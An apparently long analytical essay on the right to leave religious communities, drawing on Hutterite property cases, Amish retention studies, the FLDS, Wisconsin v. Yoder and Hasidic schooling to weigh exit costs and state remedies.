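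The case is also hard to place in Barry's classes. Losing a farm and a house looks like an external cost, since a person can plough a field whatever he believes. But Hutterites hold property in common because their religion requires it. A colony that had to pay out individual shares would give up part of its faith, so it could call the loss of the farm intrinsic to leaving a group without private property. Neither classification is obviously wrong, and the choice between them largely decides the case.

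Lakeside, another Manitoba colony, later expelled several members for insubordination. In 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada voided the expulsions because the men had not received adequate notice. It ruled that an association must follow its own rules when it expels a member, and must give the member notice and a fair hearing before an unbiased tribunal. The colony then gave proper notice and expelled the men again. A Manitoba court upheld the second expulsions, and even with fair procedure the men had no claim to a share of the colony's property, though they had lived there all their lives.

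Courts do not always enforce even this protection. *Canadian Supreme Court Refuses to Invalidate Archbishop's Expulsion of Church Members* describes a 2021 case in which an Ethiopian Orthodox archbishop expelled five people who had criticized his handling of an alleged heresy. They said they had been given no chance to hear or contest the charges. The court refused to intervene, holding that members of voluntary associations have "no free-standing right to procedural fairness". A fair hearing can prevent a mistaken or malicious expulsion, but it doesn't help a member whom the colony correctly expels and sends away with no money.

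### Nothing, a start or a share

A colony could give departing members nothing, enough to start again, or a proportionate share of its wealth. In the exit-cost model, the last two have different effects. The original member's life inside is worth 100 to her, and she would get 30 by leaving. A payment worth 50 would cancel her exit cost and raise the value of leaving to 80. She would still prefer to stay, but the leaders could add only 20 units of new burdens before leaving became just as good. With a share worth 80, leaving would be worth 110. She would then leave even though she likes the colony better than anywhere else, because the colony would in effect be paying her to go.

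A colony has a reasonable objection to dividing its assets. If a fifth of its members left with a fifth of its wealth, it might have to sell land that the others live on, and those who feared being last might leave early. The objection is weaker against a smaller payment, and a colony that could afford to give each leaver a year's rent cannot refuse on the ground that it would collapse.

The leavers may answer that a share would not be a bribe, because they helped to create the colony's wealth. This argument is strong for a man of 50 who has worked on the farm since his teens, but weaker for a man of 20, on whom the colony may have spent more than he has produced. A court would have to choose between paying leavers what they need to cancel the exit cost and paying them the share they have earned, or combine the two.

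### Land that nobody can sell

Common ownership can keep people in a group even if its leaders don't want to hold them. Halley made this point in the Boston Review forum on Okin's essay, in response to Will Kymlicka, who had defended native tribes that hold their land in common to stop outsiders from buying it. Kymlicka granted that members might find it harder to borrow money, since they would have less property to offer as security, but treated this as a by-product of a legitimate policy.

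Halley replies that most members of such a tribe have no property they could sell. Common ownership therefore blocks one of the usual ways to leave, which is to "sell or lease your land and move away from the tribe". People who badly need money will feel this most, and those who can't afford to travel are stuck whether or not the group meant to keep them. She sees little difference between tribal land and the property of the Hutterites, which Kymlicka thought did conflict with members' autonomy.

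Halley does not conclude that tribes should divide their land. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the United States broke up reservations into individual holdings. White buyers and tenants then made ruinous deals with the owners and moved in among them, which devastated tribal life. If every member can sell, those who want to remain may lose their community. A tribe could avoid this danger by paying leavers in money instead of land, but many tribes have little money.

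Groups can also penalize a leaver's children. Halley discusses the Santa Clara Pueblo, whose rules granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did. A young woman there could marry whomever she liked, but if she married an outsider, her children could never join. The rule penalized children, who had made no such choice, for their mother's partial departure from the group. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that the tribe was immune from suit and dismissed a challenge to the rule.

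### Losing one's sense of self

The model assumes a member can compare two lives and subtract the cost of leaving. Fagan thinks some members cannot make that comparison. He distinguishes three ways a culture can constrain a person's choices.

1. It forbids what she wants to do, or gives her very few options. A Muslim woman who wants to marry a non-Muslim man may find that religious law rules it out.
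2. It leaves the option open but attaches bad consequences to it. A daughter may refuse an arranged marriage, but her family will banish her.
3. It leaves the option open, but taking it would mean losing her sense of who she is or changing it radically.

Fagan argues that theories of exit cover only the first two. His example of the third is the abused Hindu wife whose religion has taught her that being a wife makes her a mature woman. In the passage he quotes about a husband being a god, the speaker also says, "My culture is like blood coursing through every vein in my body." A woman who leaves such a marriage has to become somebody else, and Fagan doubts many people could do it.

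What a wife gains or loses by leaving is hard to express as a number. Before leaving, she may value life outside at 30, because she judges it as a devout wife. Five years later she may value it at 90. She has no neutral standpoint from which to choose between the two figures. Fagan also observes that marriage means such different things in different cultures that no single scale can measure what women lose by ending it.

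One objection is that nobody's identity comes entirely from their culture, so people can always step back from it. Fagan replies that some women experience their attachment to their culture as part of who they are, and that a theory of exit should not assume otherwise. He makes no general claim about the self, and he accepts that many people question the roles they grew up with and that many leave and flourish.

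The woman he quotes is ambiguous evidence for this claim. She calls the honour she had to uphold "false", so she was already able to criticise it. She endured ten years of physical abuse and eventually killed her husband. Perhaps she could criticise the honour code but still found leaving unthinkable. But she also faced slander and isolation if she left, which belong to Fagan's second kind of constraint. We cannot tell from her story how far each constraint kept her from leaving, and an outsider would find this difficult to judge in most cases.

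Barry would presumably count the loss of self as an intrinsic cost of exit, and the state cannot prevent it. A person who gives up the priesthood or a career in the army may feel something similar, without anyone having wronged him. A group's leaders are more open to criticism if they exploit a member's attachment to the group. Like Gehlbach's loyal members, a wife who cannot imagine herself outside the group will put up with almost anything, so a husband or elder knows he can add to her burdens without driving her out. Fagan would keep the right of exit, but he wants its defenders to set out what a person needs to use it, which brings him close to Okin.

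### The right to a fair exit

Most of these arguments concern whether leaving costs a member too much. Rouméas also asks who bears the costs. In *The right to a fair exit* (2023), she argues that people should be able to leave an association without bearing costs that are excessive or *undue*, meaning unfairly placed on them. She thinks the older right of exit mainly protected people from excessive costs. She argues that the state should also see that the two sides divide the costs of parting fairly, in divorce and employment as well as in religious groups.

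Divorce shows why both conditions matter. Suppose that parting costs a couple 60 units, and that the wife bears 50 and the husband 10 because she gave up her career to raise their children. She can still afford a decent flat, so her costs may not be excessive, but they may well be undue, since both of them benefited from an arrangement whose risks fell mainly on her. If a poorer couple bore 30 units each and neither could pay the rent, their costs would be fairly divided but still excessive.

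Fairness can also impose obligations on the person who leaves. A colony's only electrician might announce at harvest time that he is leaving the next day. If he could give a month's notice without hardship, the colony can reasonably ask him to. It could not reasonably ask him to stay for ten years, because that would take away his freedom to leave in order to spare the other members the burdens of his departure.

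On this approach, the result in *Hofer* looks hard to defend. The colony kept everything the men's work had helped to build, and the men lost their homes and their security in old age. But an equal share for every leaver might also be unfair, particularly to elderly members who gave up their own chance to save in return for a promise of care. A fair settlement would probably lie between the two and depend on the leaver's years of work, his needs and what the colony could afford. Rouméas's account would also cover a leaver with rich relatives outside, although a test of excessive costs would not. He could live comfortably without a payment, but that doesn't entitle the colony to the whole value of his work.

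Toleration liberals will ask who decides what is fair. If Hutterites believe that God forbids private property, a judge who divides a colony's land is enforcing a rule they reject. American courts took this worry seriously after one branch of the Hutterite Church split in the 1990s. Members of the minority at two colonies in the United States sued over the property, and the courts refused to hear the cases because a decision would have meant settling a religious dispute.

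A court that refuses to decide is not neutral either, since whoever already controls the land keeps it. Enforcing the trust, as Canadian courts do, is also not neutral and can produce strange results. Esau cites an Ontario case from 1867 in which nearly all of a congregation had changed denominations, including the man who had given the land. The judge suggested that they could not keep their church against even one member who remained faithful to the original terms.

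In Manitoba the split divided about a hundred colonies almost evenly, and both sides went to court over the assets of several of them. The leaders then agreed to divide the property at those colonies in proportion to each side's numbers. This ended most of the litigation, though they later went back to court over what the agreement meant. The agreement weakens the claim that Hutterite belief rules out any division of a colony's wealth. But it was between two large factions that both considered themselves Hutterites and could do each other a great deal of damage. A single member who changes his religion has no such bargaining power, so he will get a fair division only if the colony offers one or a court orders it.

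## What happens to people who can leave or do leave

A Hutterite who changes his religion at 50 has already given his colony most of his working life. The Amish, who are also Anabaptists, decide much earlier whether to join their church. Most are baptized in their late teens or early twenties, and they are not members until then. From about 16 they have a period called *rumspringa*, or "running around", when they may live partly outside the church's rules. Some buy cars or wear ordinary clothes, and the church cannot discipline them because they have not joined it.

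Amish practice is much closer than Gloriavale's to Locke's idea that people join a church of their own accord, and most young people do join. In 2005 the political theorist Steven Mazie put the share at around 90 per cent. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts it at 85 per cent or more, for a population of 421,200. A toleration liberal could say that these people have seen the alternative and still prefer a strict life.

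Young Amish people who choose baptism may well prefer Amish life. But nearly everyone they love is Amish, and they left school after the eighth grade, at about 14, so outside they would be looking for work without a high school diploma. A few years of parties and borrowed cars do not teach them how to live among strangers. Any of these reasons could lead a young person to baptism, so we cannot tell from the 85 per cent baptism rate how many prefer Amish life.

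The consequences of leaving also depend on whether a person has been baptized. Greksa and Korbin (2002), in *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish*, explain that a young person who never joins the church gives up the life of her childhood and can expect less contact with her family and less help from them. If she joins and leaves later, the church excommunicates and shuns her, which often isolates her completely. Someone who has doubts at 19, before baptism, therefore loses much less by leaving than someone whose doubts begin at 35. By 35, she probably also has children to think about, since Amish people marry at around 21 and women have about six children on average, according to an interview with the demographer Cory Anderson published by Penn State.

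### Counting the people who leave

Most of what researchers know about Amish leavers comes from directories that the settlements publish for their own use. US Religion Census describes a typical entry, which gives a household's address, the parents' names and birth dates, and the same details for all their children, including those who have married and moved out. Researchers can use those names to trace who is still Amish.

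Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff built the largest collection of this kind. According to Amish America's *Study*, they used 71 directories published between 2009 and 2020, which covered about 90 per cent of the Amish in North America. Anderson told Penn State that about 85 per cent of people born Amish remain Amish, that the share who leave seems to have fallen recently, and that those who leave tend to stay close to Amish populations.

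Retention figures measure different things. Elizabethtown College counts children who join the Amish church as young adults, so a man who is baptized at 20 and leaves at 30 still counts as retained. The college says in *Population Growth* that a few members leave after baptism. Greksa and Korbin instead counted who was Amish when a directory came out, so their figures reflect later departures but don't distinguish people who left after baptism from people who never joined.

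Their study used the 1993 directory of the Geauga settlement in northeast Ohio, which listed 3,768 adult children from 674 families. Of these children, 8.3 per cent had left the Amish or appeared to have left. For about three in ten of those counted as leaving, the parents had reported nothing and the directory had no entry, so some may have been living in another Amish settlement. If all of them were, the figure would fall to about 6 per cent.

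The share that left fell steeply from one generation to the next.

| Born | Men who left | Women who left |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–1937 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| 1938–1947 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–1957 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–1967 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The youngest group was between 25 and 35 when the directory appeared, so a few more may have left since. Greksa and Korbin think most had already decided whether to stay, because people who leave usually leave young.

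Greksa and Korbin also collect studies of other settlements, most of which show losses in the same range. In the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana, the share leaving fell from about 18 per cent to 5 per cent between 1920 and 1969. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, lost between 18 and 24 per cent early in the century. In Holmes County, Ohio, 23 per cent of those born between 1935 and 1944 left, and 15 per cent of those born in the following decade. One small settlement in Illinois lost 51 per cent, but that estimate is based on only 36 families, and the settlement had just been through a series of factional quarrels.

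In Elkhart-LaGrange men were about twice as likely as women to leave, but in Geauga there was no significant difference. Neither result settles whether Okin is right that women are less able to leave, because the number who leave also depends on how many want to, and she thinks women have more reason to leave. Suppose ten in every hundred men want to leave and half of them manage it, while twenty in every hundred women want to leave and a quarter of them manage it. Five men and five women would leave, and the directory would show equal numbers even though the women were less able to go. In Elkhart-LaGrange, fewer women may have left because they were more content.

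### Why leaving became rarer

The fall in Geauga is surprising because the Amish there were seeing more of the outside world. In 1973 about 31 per cent of male household heads farmed. By 1993 only 17 per cent did, and many more worked in construction or in factories and lumber yards, often beside non-Amish people. Young women also frequently worked outside the community before they married. If people had stayed Amish mainly because they didn't know about other ways of life, this contact should have led more of them to leave.

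This is probably the best evidence of contentment among the Amish. Greksa and Korbin suggest that young people can now judge both ways of life better, and that most choose the Amish one. But they also point out that the non-Amish world changed much faster than the Amish did over the same years. A boy who left in 1985 therefore had more to learn than one who left in 1950 for a neighbouring farm with a tractor.

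Life inside may also have improved. A farmer needs 40 to 60 acres, while a factory worker needs only two to four acres to graze his horses. A young couple who could not afford a farm could therefore stay near their parents and still earn a living. Amish churches would once have excommunicated a man for taking a factory job. If they relaxed that rule partly because they feared losing their young people, the falling numbers are a success for voice as well as for exit, as Okin's use of Hirschman predicts. But the directories don't show what the church leaders were thinking.

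### Strict churches keep more of their young

The Amish belong to several affiliations with different rules, and the strictest lose the fewest people. Amish America's *Who are the Andy Weaver Amish?*, drawing on a book by Charles Hurst and David McConnell, estimates that in Holmes County the relatively liberal New Order Amish keep 60 per cent of their young people, the Old Order 86 per cent, and the Andy Weaver Amish 97 per cent. The Andy Weaver churches grew out of a 1952 dispute in which they favoured strict shunning. They also limit technology more than the Old Order and do not let young people keep cars at home.

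The Andy Weaver Amish have by far the highest retention of the three groups. Farming doesn't explain the difference, as only 6 per cent of them farm, compared with 15 per cent of the New Order. They may be happier, since people who share demanding rules may also be closer to one another, but their strictness also makes leaving harder, so retention isn't a reliable measure of satisfaction. In MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, the sociologist Donald Kraybill says that stricter groups tend to live in more secluded places and that their restrictions can make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. According to the same report, losses are below 6 per cent among more traditional families and about half among the most progressive.

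Leaving a progressive Amish group can involve little change. Kraybill says progressive families already live much like members of certain Amish-type churches that allow cars, so their children change little by joining one. Elizabethtown College excludes these car-driving churches from its Amish population. A young man who joins one may keep his faith, his trade and most of his habits, but a researcher using that definition will count him as lost, just like someone who moves away and stops believing in God.

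Amish people who move to another settlement are not counted as leavers. Greksa and Korbin found that in Geauga, between 14 and 20 per cent of each generation born before 1958 had done so. Some wanted cheaper land, and others probably wanted stricter or looser rules. Nobody shuns a family for moving, and the family can come back. This is Kukathas's archipelago on a small scale, and it seems to relieve some discontent. Among families in which at least one child had left the church, 47 per cent also had a child who had moved to another settlement, compared with 22 per cent of other families. A woman who objects to how her bishop applies the rules may find a settlement that suits her, but moving will not help if she wants to become a nurse or to preach. She will still count as retained in either settlement.

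### The lost boys and the Texas ranch

Amish churches want to keep their sons, but the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints (FLDS), a sect that kept polygamy after the main Mormon church gave it up, had reason to lose some of its own. Polygamy required fewer young men than young women. If sixty boys and sixty girls grow up together and each husband takes three wives, only twenty of the boys can marry. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath 2010) describes the "lost boys", young men who left the sect by choice or because its leader, Warren Jeffs, sent them away.

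The boys whom Jeffs sent away from the FLDS had no choice, and the sect had a strong interest in keeping the girls. A table of leavers by sex could therefore wrongly suggest that the men were free to go and the women were content. The same doubt applies to the mostly male list of teenagers who left Gloriavale.

Even the boys who left voluntarily had mixed results. Ben-Porath says that separating their lives from the sect was long and painful, and that many experienced isolation, substance abuse and unemployment. She doesn't say how many, and these troubles could have come from a poor education, the loss of their families, or things that happened to them before they left. The boys might also have been unhappy if they had stayed. Ben-Porath also suggests that their example may discourage others from leaving. When a leader sends a boy out with no money or schooling, everyone else sees what leaving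 is like, even if the leader doesn't intend this.

Officials later removed 439 children and young women from the sect's Yearning for Zion ranch in Texas. They were acting on allegations that Jeffs and several other men had committed rape and child abuse and had forced under-age girls to marry. Some of the women said they did not want to go. In 2008 the Texas courts ordered the state to return most of the children to their parents.

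Ben-Porath notes that the removal seemed to offer a mass exit to some of the sect's most vulnerable members, but it could not show how many of them would have left if they had been free to. A young woman whom the police drive away has not decided to leave, and if she asks to go home, she may be asking because of her convictions, because she is afraid of a strange place, or because she wants to be with her mother. The state still had good reason to investigate the alleged crimes, whatever the women preferred.

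### Wives who stay with violent husbands

Sawitri Saharso studied abused Hindustani wives in the Netherlands. They had the same right to divorce as their neighbours, but risked losing their community if they used it. Fagan adds that their religion strictly forbade divorce and remarriage, and that their families had generally raised them to believe a wife must obey her husband unconditionally.

If Hindustani wives in the Netherlands divorced less often than secular wives, the reason could be that most of them were happier in their marriages, but it could also be that many abused wives stayed because they had nowhere to go. Fagan assumes that marriage suits the great majority of Hindu women, and he stresses that Hindu culture does not explicitly condone abuse and is not the only culture in which it occurs. But he criticizes theorists who treat every woman who has not tried to leave as satisfied,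 or who judge how bad conditions are by the number of women who speak against them.

Saharso's evidence about abused wives has the opposite limitation. It can show in detail how a woman with a legal right to leave comes to stay with a man who beats her, but not how common such cases are. These women needed more than a divorce law, but Fagan goes too far when he calls the practical opportunity to leave non-existent. He grants a page later that, by their own testimony, some of them could reflect on their lives and change them.

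### Who answers a survey of leavers

Surveys of former members are one way to learn what life outside is worth to a member. Paul Nisly, a professor at Messiah College in Pennsylvania who came from an Old Order Amish family, wrote to 81 former Amish church members to ask why they had continued their education and what had happened to them as a result. Peaceful Societies reports that 66 replied, an excellent response for a questionnaire, and that 61 of the replies were usable.

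But everyone he wrote to had at least a bachelor's degree. Those 61 people can show doubtful Amish teenagers that someone who left school at 14 may still graduate from college, but not how leavers usually fare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 leavers earn degrees, and that 90 of those graduates do well, compared with only 300 of the other 900. A survey of the graduates alone would suggest that 90 per cent of leavers do well, when the true figure is 39 per cent.

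Other ways of finding leavers bias the results in the opposite direction. A charity that houses people in their first weeks outside meets those who had nobody to stay with, and a therapist meets those who are unhappy. Journalists and courts hear from people with a complaint and the confidence to make it, like the women who testified against Gloriavale. Hardly any of these samples will include people who left, disliked life outside and went back, or people who left quietly and no longer think of themselves as former members.

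Even a representative survey of leavers would not show what a member who has stayed could expect if she left. Leavers will have higher incomes than she would if they are mostly the ablest and most determined members. But if elders mostly push out boys with no schooling, as Jeffs did, the leavers' troubles may be worse than hers would be. To correct for this, a researcher would need to know what leavers and stayers were like before anyone left, including their schooling, their health and how they got on with their parents.

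The Amish directories are an unusually good starting point because they list every child in a household with a date of birth. A researcher could draw names at random from everyone born in a given decade and then look for those people wherever they had gone. The sample would include successful leavers, unsuccessful ones and those who stayed. People whose parents gave no address would be hard to find, and they may be the ones with the worst relations with their families.

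A study comparing people who leave with people who stay should ask both groups the same questions about income, schooling, health and contact with relatives, and should report men and women separately. It should also record whether each leaver had been baptized, because an average for family contact that combined people who never joined the church with people it had shunned would misrepresent both groups.

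### Telling contentment from entrapment

A member is trapped, in the sense used here, if she would leave were it not for what she would lose by leaving. In two imaginary settlements, 90 of every 100 young people join the church. In the first, 88 of them would join even if leaving meant losing little. In the second, only 50 would, and the other 40 join because they cannot face what they would lose. Both settlements have a retention rate of 90 per cent, so even an accurate count of who stays would not show how many are trapped.

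Researchers could learn why members stay in a group by seeing what happens when leaving becomes easier but life inside stays the same. Retention would hardly change if members stay because they want to, and would fall a lot if they stay because leaving is too hard. Researchers cannot ethically make people's lives harder to test this, but they can look for cases where leaving became easier or harder for some members and not for others.

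Having a sibling outside may make it easier to leave. Among Amish families in Geauga, at least one younger child left in 60 per cent of those whose first-born had left, compared with 15 per cent of those whose first-born stayed. An older sibling outside can offer a bed, an introduction to an employer and the company of a relative. If this help explains the difference, many young people in other families would also leave if they had somebody to go to, which is evidence of entrapment. But the same unhappy home may have driven several children out. About 15 per cent of the families that lost any children lost four or more, and these families accounted for 37 per cent of all leavers. Comparing families whose older child settled nearby with those whose older child moved across the country would help separate the two explanations, since both had already lost a child but only a sibling nearby could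 easily take in a younger one.

Parents can also keep their children in the group by giving them material help. One study of Lancaster, cited by Greksa and Korbin, found that the children of men who did not farm were 5.7 times as likely to leave as farmers' children. The study attributed this to farmers having saved enough to help their children buy land. In Geauga, Greksa and Korbin found no significant difference between the two groups after excluding men with unusual jobs. If the Lancaster explanation is right, some children there stayed because their parents made Amish life better for them, as the clinic did when it widened the gap without wronging anyone.

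Converts give a rough idea of how people behave when they already know the outside world. Anderson and Thiehoff found only 154 people raised outside who had joined the Amish in almost a century. Amish America reports that many of them later left, and that the two researchers would have expected a high risk of leaving among the converts' children too. Leaving is easier for a convert because she has usually been to high school and has relatives outside the Amish. But she also did not grow up speaking the language or loving the life, and with so few converts it is hard to tell how much each of these differences explains why many left.

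A change in the law is more promising because it affects thousands of people who did not choose it. *Making Sect Life Better* (Wang 2009) uses the Supreme Court's unexpected 1972 ruling in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which exempted Amish children from compulsory high school. Wang, an economist, wanted to explain why the Amish would collectively reject schooling that normally raises earnings. Wang identifies Amish people in the US census by their language, Pennsylvania Dutch, and compares them before and after the ruling.

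The same comparison could help test for entrapment. If Amish teenagers who had to attend high school left more often than those who came of age after the ruling, then schooling affects who stays. The Geauga figures are consistent with this. The group born between 1958 and 1967, which reached 14 from 1972 onwards, left at less than half the rate of the group before it. But the rate had already been falling for thirty years, and some Amish parents had refused to send their children to high school before the ruling allowed it.

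Even a clear result could have two explanations. High school might help a girl leave by teaching her what she needs to find a job, or it might make her want to leave by giving her new friends and ambitions. Only in the first case was the girl without schooling trapped. Using language to find people in the census also excludes women who leave, marry outside the group and stop speaking Pennsylvania Dutch, even though the study needs to count them.

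For that reason somebody would also have to talk to the people who stay. An interviewer could ask a newly baptized woman, alone and in confidence, whether she would still have joined if she could have kept seeing her family on the same terms without joining, or if someone had offered to pay for high school. Her answers would be guesses, and she might give the ones her parents would like. Asking her again at 35 would show whether she had changed her mind after leaving had become harder.

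## How a state can make leaving possible

Suppose interviews showed that 40 of the 90 young people who join a church do so only because they cannot face what they would lose by living outside it. A liberal state that wanted to help them could start from Galston's four conditions for a meaningful right of exit: knowledge, capacity, psychology and fitness. Meeting some of these conditions would require officials to intervene in the group much more than meeting others.

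A member meets the *knowledge* condition if she is aware of other ways of life. A state can do a lot to make members aware of them without intervening in the group. The midwife who delivers her baby, or the registrar who records her marriage, could give her a phone number to call. The task is harder where leaders control what members read. *The Right to Exit Religion* (Rothschild 2025) describes the Hasidim of New York, strictly observant Jews whose leaders forbid television, the internet, and secular books and newspapers. The state would probably have to reach children there at school to tell them about other ways of life.

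The *capacity* condition requires her to be able to assess those other lives. She needs to read the wider society's language well and have some practice in comparing different accounts of the world. Both take years, so the state would have to set part of the curriculum and send inspectors to check that it is being taught.

The *psychological* condition is freedom from brainwashing. The state can prosecute a leader who threatens to hurt a woman if she leaves, and it can pay for a counsellor after she has left. To do more, it would have to supervise what parents and preachers tell children about hell. It would also need a way to distinguish indoctrination from an ordinary religious upbringing, and the court's own expert in the Gloriavale case could not provide one.

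A member meets the *fitness* condition if she could take part in at least one other way of life. For this she needs a common language, a way to earn money, identity papers and somewhere to sleep. An adult can get most of these after she leaves, so the state can usually avoid interfering in the group. Basic schooling is the exception, since a man who starts learning to read English at 20 has to do it while paying rent.

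Galston does not think the state may use every means that would satisfy his conditions for exit. In *Freedom of Conscience*, Galston (2004) puts the burden of proof on a state that interferes with people living by their own idea of what gives life meaning. His example is a Pennsylvania school board that made the children of Jehovah's Witnesses salute the flag, which their faith treated as idolatry. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1940 and reversed itself in a similar case three years later. Galston would ask whether the harm the state fears is a real threat, whether it has a causal link to the policy, and whether the remedy does as little damage to liberty as possible while still working. The compulsory salute failed all three tests. A lesson in English grammar does much better, partly because a pupil can learn it without professing anything.

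### Wisconsin v. Yoder

Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16 and convicted Amish parents who had taken their 14- and 15-year-olds out after eighth grade. The parents said high school would expose their children to a world their faith told them to live apart from. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the free exercise of religion entitled them to an exemption.

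Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the value of an education depends on the life it prepares a child for. The Amish taught their teenagers farming and housekeeping, which he considered ideal preparation for adult life among the Amish. He feared that compulsory high school would force the community to assimilate or leave Wisconsin.

The state answered that some of these children would leave the Amish. Burger accepted that the state had an interest in preparing them for life elsewhere, but thought that one or two more years of school would add little. Amish children learned to read, write and do arithmetic, and a study had found that their eighth-graders did about as well as other children in these skills. He was satisfied that those who left could support themselves.

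Justice Byron White, joined by two other justices, put more weight on leaving. He wrote that some Amish children might wish to become "nuclear physicists, ballet dancers, computer programmers, or historians", and that a state could properly try to give them an option other than the life they knew. He accepted the exemption because eight years of school had taught them to read and write, and because Wisconsin had not shown that they would be unable to learn more later. He said it would have been a "very different case" if the parents' religion had forbidden all schooling.

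Justice William Douglas thought the Court should have heard from the children. He agreed to the exemption only for Frieda Yoder, who had testified that she shared her parents' view of high school, and dissented over two other children, whom nobody had asked. The legal scholar Emily Buss, whom Rothschild quotes, doubts that Frieda's testimony meant much, because she answered leading questions in open court in front of her family's minister. A judge could learn more from a private conversation, though a 14-year-old girl who has to go home afterwards may still be careful about what she says.

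Seven justices decided the case. Rothschild adds the three votes for White's opinion to Douglas's and concludes that a majority made the exemption depend on the children's ability to leave. This count is a little generous, since Douglas opposed the exemption for two of the three children. The justices also wrote mostly about the state's interest in preparing children, and much less about a right that a child could enforce. Rothschild accepts this and settles for calling exit a constitutional principle, which legislatures would mostly have to carry out. Judges can still use the principle by making sure, before they exempt a group from a school law, that the children will learn enough to live somewhere else.

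The Supreme Court has since strengthened parents' claims under *Yoder*. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), a dispute over LGBTQ-inclusive lessons in public schools, it said that *Yoder* states a general principle rather than a special exception for the Amish. Rothschild welcomes this wider reading but objects that the majority ignored children's interest in being able to leave.

### What schools should teach

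White asked only for basic literacy. Many autonomy liberals want schools to also help children think critically about the life they were born into. In *Crowder's Value Pluralism*, Jones sets out one argument for this by the political theorist George Crowder, which starts from *value pluralism*, the view that there are many genuine goods, that they sometimes conflict, and that there is often no common scale for ranking them. Someone choosing between solidarity and independence, for example, can pick at random or look for a good reason, and to find one she must be able to think for herself. Crowder therefore wants the state to combine a robust freedom of exit with schooling that develops this ability, even in communities that do not want such schooling.

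Jones objects that the policy, though adopted for the sake of many goods, would leave a society with fewer of them if enough communities changed to follow it. A community that prizes obedience, for example, would have to raise children who question it. Crowder can reply that autonomy is only a means of choosing among goods, but to an Amish bishop it looks more like a rival way of life. Rothschild favours compulsory secular schooling but admits that it cannot be neutral. A person who leaves a group has to enter some particular society, and the skills she needs to leave are the ones that society happens to value.

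Ben-Porath adds that schooling for autonomy may hurt the children it is meant to help. If an Orthodox Jewish girl sat in a mixed classroom and learned to question her upbringing, her community might decide that she was unfit to marry. If her parents feared this, they could also move her to a private school or teach her at home, where she would not be taught the public curriculum.

These objections are strong against schools that try to make children autonomous, but weaker against schools that teach them what they would need to leave. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* (2006) defends the more modest aim, arguing that students need not choose all their beliefs rationally as long as they have a reasonable ability to leave a community when membership becomes too painful. Galston's position is close to this. According to Ben-Porath, he opposes schooling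 for autonomy because it might spill over into people's private lives. Yet in *Liberal Pluralism* he says that education must recognize children's growing capacity for sound independent judgment. This is less modest than it sounds, since children may use that judgment to question their religious leaders.

Even a modest education standard would require some schools to change a lot. About 100,000 children attend more than 200 Hasidic schools in New York. Rothschild, who attended Hasidic schools himself, reports that many of them teach little or no mathematics, science, history or English, and that many graduates can barely read or write English. Boys get less secular teaching than girls because they spend most or all of their day on religious texts that girls may not study.

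Galston's test would allow the state to require English and arithmetic in these schools. A young man who cannot read a job advertisement faces a real harm, his schooling helped to cause it, and teachers could prevent it without changing the rest of his religious studies. The test would not allow the state to make boys and girls share a classroom for this purpose, because they could learn the same English in separate classrooms.

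Ben-Porath would not require such teaching as preparation for exit, but she says that children must acquire the knowledge and skills to take part in society as civic equals. Someone who cannot understand a lease or a ballot paper cannot take part as an equal, so her standard seems to require much of the schooling she rejects when autonomy liberals ask for it.

New York law already sets minimum standards for private schools. In June 2023, New York City concluded that 18 Hasidic schools were breaking the law, and that five others complied only because of their links to state-approved high school programmes. Rothschild says the state has consistently failed to enforce its standards against Hasidic schools and has recently scaled them back. The law has therefore done little for the boys in those 18 schools.

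The schools are difficult to regulate partly because they also control how parents live. They require parents to keep computers, secular books and even pets out of the home, and they can expel a child whose parents disobey. The community then ostracizes the family. An official who threatens to close such a school is threatening the leaders' main means of governing adults, so even a disagreement about teaching arithmetic can become a dispute over who runs the community.

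### Mazie's dilemma

Steven Mazie argues that liberals who want to make it easier to leave the Amish face a dilemma. Reforms strong enough to make exit realistic would end Amish life as it now exists, while weaker ones would preserve that life but change little for anyone who wants to leave. Donald Kraybill, whom Rothschild quotes, gives some support to the claim that effective reforms would end Amish life. He writes that upbringing and social forces "funnel" Amish young people "toward church membership". To stop this, a state would have to change how Amish parents raise their children, and that upbringing is a large part of what makes the children Amish.

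The dilemma is most persuasive about reforms that change life inside the group, but it may be too pessimistic even about those. It rests on the assumption that Amish life would collapse if young people knew more of the world and could do more in it. In Geauga, fewer Amish children left during the same decades that many more Amish people began working beside outsiders. Two more years of school might lead some members to leave the church without destroying it.

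The first half of the dilemma fails for reforms that work outside the group. If the state offers every leaver housing and tuition worth 30, the value of leaving in the exit-cost model rises from 30 to 60, without the state inspecting the group or changing what Amish children are taught. A member who values her life inside at 45 will now leave, while one who values it at 100 will still stay. The members who stay also benefit, as they would if the group itself paid leavers, because the leaders can add fewer burdens before losing them.

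Mazie could answer that if leaving were easier, enough people might leave to end the community anyway. The Amish birth rate makes this unlikely. Couples have about six children, so a settlement that kept only half of its young people would still more than replace their parents. The church would grow more slowly than it does now, but a liberal has no reason to regret this if those who left never wanted to belong.

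The other half of the dilemma is harder to escape. If a young woman stays because she would lose her mother by leaving, tuition and a flat will make little difference, and the state cannot order her mother to keep seeing her.

### Obstacles that courts create

The state creates some of the barriers to leaving, and it can remove these without intervening in the group. Rothschild describes custody disputes in New York between a Hasidic parent and one who has left. Courts there have given custody to the Hasidic parent, ordered the children to stay in Hasidic schools, and required the parent who left to follow the schools' religious rules at home. Members who hear about such cases will learn that they may lose custody of their children if they leave.

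Judges have a reason for such orders, because a child whose parents separate may need her school and friends to stay the same. But a court can keep a child in her school without requiring her mother to live as a Hasid.

Courts can also refuse to enforce promises that bind people after they leave. In *Bixler v. Superior Court* (2022), former Scientologists had reported alleged rapes to the police and then sued the church for harassment. The church relied on agreements in which the former members had permanently promised to take any dispute to Scientology's own arbitrators. A California appeal court refused to enforce the promise against people who had left the faith, holding that the First Amendment gives individuals a right to leave a religion. Two law professors who supported the church's appeal objected that no earlier ruling had allowed people to break a contract to make leaving a faith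 easier.

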